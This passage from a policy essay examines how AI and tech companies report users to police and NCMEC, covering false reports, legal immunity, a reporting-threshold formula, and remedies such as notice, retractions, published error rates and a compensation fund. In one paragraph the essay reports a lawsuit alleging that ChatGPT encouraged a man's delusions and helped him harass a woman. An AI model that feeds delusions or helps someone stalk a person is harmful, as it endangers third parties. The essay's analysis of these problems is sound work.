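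A claim that a report is inaccurate faces the same difficulty as a defamation claim, though. "This user wrote that he would kill someone" may be accurate even if the user was writing a novel. To get a correction, he would need the company to add something to the record, such as "the police found that this was fiction".

Article 22 of the GDPR, which Cheon and colleagues cite in support of human review, provides a right to human intervention in automated decisions. It would suit a system like Michigan's, in which software found people guilty by itself. But a company whose reviewer approves each referral could say that a person made the decision, so the right may give little help to someone accused after a reviewer simply agreed with the software.

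### Companies sued for staying silent

Most people who are wrongly reported struggle to sue, but companies already face lawsuits for not reporting. British Columbia's government has sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that an earlier warning to police could have helped prevent it, according to The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*.

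When OpenAI closed the killer's first account, its leaders saw no credible and imminent plan. If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI couldn't honestly have used the emergency exception then and would have needed another one. Cheon and colleagues mention an exception for messages that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but this fits poorly with software that searches for threats. So a company could conceivably be sued for disclosing a conversation or for withholding it.

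In a San Francisco lawsuit, an anonymous woman says ChatGPT encouraged her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, she alleges that OpenAI's tools had flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons". The company suspended his access, then restored it after a human review. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025. In January 2026, police arrested him on charges including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he was free again after a procedural error.

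Her complaint shows how companies could face lawsuits if they corrected their mistakes more readily. Mark wanted Google to restore his account after a person had looked at it again. If a company restores 1,000 accounts and one of the users later hurts somebody, the victim's lawyer will present that decision as negligence, while nobody will sue over the 999 correct ones. A cautious legal department might reasonably conclude that the company should never restore an account flagged for violence.

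Some scholars would give companies a limited legal duty instead of leaving the matter to lawsuits. Cheon and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Lior, modelled on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that requires therapists to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if a patient poses a serious danger of violence. A California statute refers to a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A duty with similar limits would cover Darren Zhou's messages about killing his ex-girlfriend, but not vague anger at the world. It would have helped less in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI has not described a named target in the June 2025 conversations.

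Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor quoted by The AZB, thinks developers could help prevent violence by notifying police, but warns that reporting every suspicious message could overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms. A narrow duty to report partly addresses his concern, but its limits will only work if courts don't punish companies for not reporting cases outside them.

### The price of a false report

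A company that decides whether to report weighs its own costs, which can differ greatly from the costs to everyone else. Let F be what it expects to lose by staying silent about a real case, and C what it expects to lose by sending a false report. If p is the probability that the case is real, the company saves money by reporting when

p > C / (F + C)

This has the same form as the threshold for a worthwhile report, H / (B + H), but C leaves out most of the harm to the innocent person.

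Suppose a large company that ignores an image that turns out to be illegal has a 1% chance of receiving the maximum fine for a first failure to report, $850,000. Then F is $8,500. If a false report costs $10 in staff time and immunity removes the risk of a lawsuit, the company should report any image with more than about a 1 in 850 chance of being illegal. Under the old maximum of $150,000, the threshold would have been about 1 in 150, so the higher fine reduced the evidence needed to make a report worthwhile.

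If one falsely reported person in twenty could recover $20,000, a false report would cost the company $1,010 on average, and the threshold would rise to about 11%. The company would then have a reason to recheck doubtful family photos, but would still report any picture it thought was probably illegal.

Amazon behaved as the formula predicts. According to Pfefferkorn, it told Bloomberg that it believed it had "over-reported these cases to NCMEC to avoid accidentally missing something". It was explaining why it had made a huge number of reports about its AI training data, a high percentage of which it said were false positives. No users suffered as a result, but NCMEC still had to process the reports.

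Too many reports can also reduce the number of real offenders the police catch. For example, a police unit with 1,000 hours to investigate reports from companies has less time for each one as more arrive.

| Company's policy | Reports | Real cases among them | Hours per report | Chance of solving a real case | Real cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report strong evidence only | 100 | 50 | 10 | 80% | 40 |
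| Report anything suspicious | 1,000 | 80 | 1 | 30% | 24 |

Under the second policy, the company reports 30 more real cases, but the police solve 16 fewer cases and investigate 920 innocent people instead of 50. The company is safer under this policy because nobody can accuse it of staying silent about any of the 80 real cases.

The result depends on how quickly officers can recognise a false report. If they could dismiss each of the 920 false reports in six minutes, they would have about 908 hours left for the 80 real cases, or about 11 hours each. At an 80% success rate they would solve 64, and reporting more would be better. But a transcript in which someone describes killing a classmate may take days to check.

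### Why companies want immunity

The strongest argument for immunity is that companies don't have to look for abuse material. Section 2258A requires them to report the material they know about, but expressly does not require them to monitor users or scan files. Pfefferkorn warns that if users could routinely sue over reports, companies might stop looking. They would then know about less abuse material, so they would report less and face fewer lawsuits. Abused children whom Google's classifier would have found might remain undiscovered.

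She also argues that courts couldn't handle the cases, since companies made nearly 36 million reports in 2023. If one report in 1,000 accused an innocent person and one in 100 of those people sued, there would be 360 lawsuits a year, which large companies could defend. If half the reports accused innocent people and the same share sued, there would be 180,000. Nobody can say which example is closer to the truth, because the companies and NCMEC don't publish how often reports accuse innocent people. Users have seldom sued so far. Pfefferkorn's search for lawsuits involving section 2258B found only two before Lawshe's, against AT&T in 2013 and against Meta and Yahoo in 2020, and both failed.

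Requiring people to check every picture would have drawbacks too. Meta made 85% of the 2023 reports and would need many more moderators. Looking at abuse images harms moderators, and some have sued their employers over the trauma. Review might not have prevented Lawshe's arrest. Pfefferkorn asks why he was arrested if, as he says, anyone could see that the pictures showed adults. One possible answer is automation bias, because an officer who reads that a company has seen a prepubescent child may expect to see one in the picture. Another is that the people in the pictures weren't as obviously adults as he claims.

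She doubts that courts could separate mistaken reports from unfounded ones, since plaintiffs would call every mistake "unfounded". A narrower rule would avoid much of this problem. A company could keep its immunity for automatic reports as long as each report passed on the tag from NCMEC's list and truthfully said that nobody had looked at the file. It would lose immunity if it claimed a check that never happened, which its own records could show. The rule would require no extra moderators, and police would know from the report that nobody had verified the match, though they might then need a warrant to open the file.

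The case for immunity is weaker for chatbot referrals. OpenAI makes only 200 a quarter, compared with millions of abuse reports, so it can have several people read each conversation and record their reasons. It can also reasonably be expected to check how its 800 predictions a year turned out. But making it pay for every harmless user it referred would discourage it from reporting credible threats, which potential victims need it to do.

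### Remedies that don't depend on proving malice

The first remedy is to tell people they have been reported. Someone who never learns of a report can't correct it, and many American states allow only a year or two to sue for defamation. Mark received the letter about the police investigation ten months after Google reported him. Cheon and colleagues would require companies that delay or omit notice to record their reason, such as the risk of alerting a suspect. American health privacy rules offer a milder model, in which patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records, including those made to avert a serious threat. OpenAI could give users such a list on request after a fixed period, such as a year, unless the police asked it to wait.

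An appeal would help only if the company considered new evidence. Mark appealed to Google twice, and the second time he included a police report that cleared him. A useful rule would require someone who took no part in the original decision to reopen the case when police or a court find the person innocent. Companies will hesitate to restore accounts while doing so can be used against them in court. Legislators could solve that by protecting a company that restores an account when documents show its owner was cleared, just as they protect it when it reports in good faith.

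Even after a company clears an account, NCMEC and every police force that handled the report may keep a copy. The company should therefore send a retraction to whoever received the report, and each recipient should pass it on. OpenAI already sends follow-up reports with more information on very serious cases, and a similar message could withdraw a mistaken report. The law requires the company to preserve the reported material for a year, up from 90 days before 2024, so it can't delete the material as soon as it retracts the report. Nor should it, since the accused person may need the material for a lawsuit.

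Published error rates would also help people who have never been reported. Police could use them to decide how much to trust a company's reports. Lawshe lost part of his case partly because he had no such figure, and people in his position would then have one. Companies are therefore unlikely to publish it voluntarily. According to Cheon and colleagues' summary, Christakis has written that emergency disclosure rules were designed for email and that companies' referral criteria, volumes and error rates remain largely undisclosed. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) makes nineteen recommendations to companies, courts, regulators and legislators.

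A legal duty to publish accuracy figures would need protection against manipulation. A company could improve its precision by reporting only people who had confessed to buying a gun, or lower its apparent error rate by calling every unresolved case correct. The company would have to count unresolved reports separately, and an independent body would have to check a random sample. Police would also have to tell the company how cases ended.

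A fund could compensate people harmed by mistaken reports without a lawsuit. In Michigan's settlement, people wrongly accused of benefit fraud received an average of about $4,100. If one in 1,000 of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received in 2025 led police to investigate an innocent person, paying each of those people that amount would cost about $87 million, or roughly $4 per report. Companies could keep their immunity, and a person would only have to show that the report was wrong and harmed them.

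If the fund charged companies a flat $4 for every report, it would discourage true reports as much as false ones. Charging each company for its false reports would encourage it to check doubtful cases, but would also give it a reason to dispute every claim. An independent body would have to decide the claims, and someone with a police letter clearing him, as Mark had, should not have to prove anything more. The fund would also have to cover people falsely reported to schools and shops, who often have no such letter.
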